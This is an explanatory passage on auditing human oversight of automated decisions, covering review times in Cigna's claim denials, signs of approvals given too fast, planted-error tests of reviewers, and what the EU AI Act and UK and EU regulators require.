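The doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials, an average of 1.2 seconds each. If a proper review takes at least a minute, they could have properly reviewed at most 2% of the denials, or about 6,000.

This also limits the catch rate. Suppose the doctors can spot a wrong denial only by reading the patient's file, which takes at least a minute. If they couldn't tell in advance which files to open, they would catch at most about 2% of the wrong denials on average.

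The number of decisions can provide a similar check when no one has timed the reviews. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, according to Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*. Even with 160 working hours spent on nothing else, the doctor would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

The minimum time for a review depends on what the reviewer must check. A second may be enough to confirm that two codes don't match. But ProPublica reports that many states require company doctors to review claims before an insurer rejects them on medical grounds, and that these doctors are expected to examine patient records and use their expertise. Cigna could argue that it used medical judgement when deciding which treatments to accept for each diagnosis, but that would be a review of the rule, which can be good in general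 and still wrong for a patient with an unusual history.

A short review doesn't prove that a denial was wrong. Most of the 300,000 denials could have been correct under Cigna's coverage rules even if no doctor read the files.

A longer review time doesn't prove that the review was good either. Anoki's reviewer was still spending a median of 1.5 minutes on each 15-second ad at the end of the session, but marked half as many scenes wrong as at the start. A reviewer can also leave a draft open while doing something else. If someone approves 99 drafts in two seconds each and leaves one open for an hour, the average review time is 38 seconds.

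An organisation should therefore report the share of approvals that were too fast for the reviewer to have read the item. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word draft takes 75 seconds to read, so an approval after five seconds is a clear warning. The cutoff for "too fast" should be well below the normal reading time, because some people read quickly and others may know a standard passage by heart. If the software forces everyone to wait 75 seconds before approving, the organisation will lose this warning, because inattentive reviewers will wait too.

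### Does any rule require a measured catch rate?

Articles 14 and 50(4) of the AI Act do not require an organisation to measure its reviewers' catch rate, and neither the ICO nor the EDPS firmly expects it to. The Act does require developers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate those systems are, but it has no equivalent requirement for the accuracy of the people who oversee them.

Even a complete log of approvals would not exempt a publisher from the disclosure duty in Article 50(4) if its editors approved articles without checking them. An organisation could measure its reviewers' catch rate by running the mystery shopping exercises that the ICO describes.

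Cigna's case shows the risk of relying on signatures. Akin Gump's *Cigna Faces Class Action Lawsuit Regarding Automated Claims Decisions* (2023) reports that the plaintiffs cite the average review time of 1.2 seconds as evidence that doctors did not assess claims individually. Testing reviewers with planted errors would give an organisation in this position better evidence of whether they could catch mistakes, though poor results could help the other side.

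A legal minimum catch rate would be hard to enforce fairly, because an organisation could meet it by planting obvious errors in its tests. Requiring organisations to publish their test results and methods would be more practical. The EDPS describes a proposal by the researcher Laux that includes publishing the results of tests of human oversight. Publishing examples of the planted errors too would let outsiders judge whether the test was too easy.
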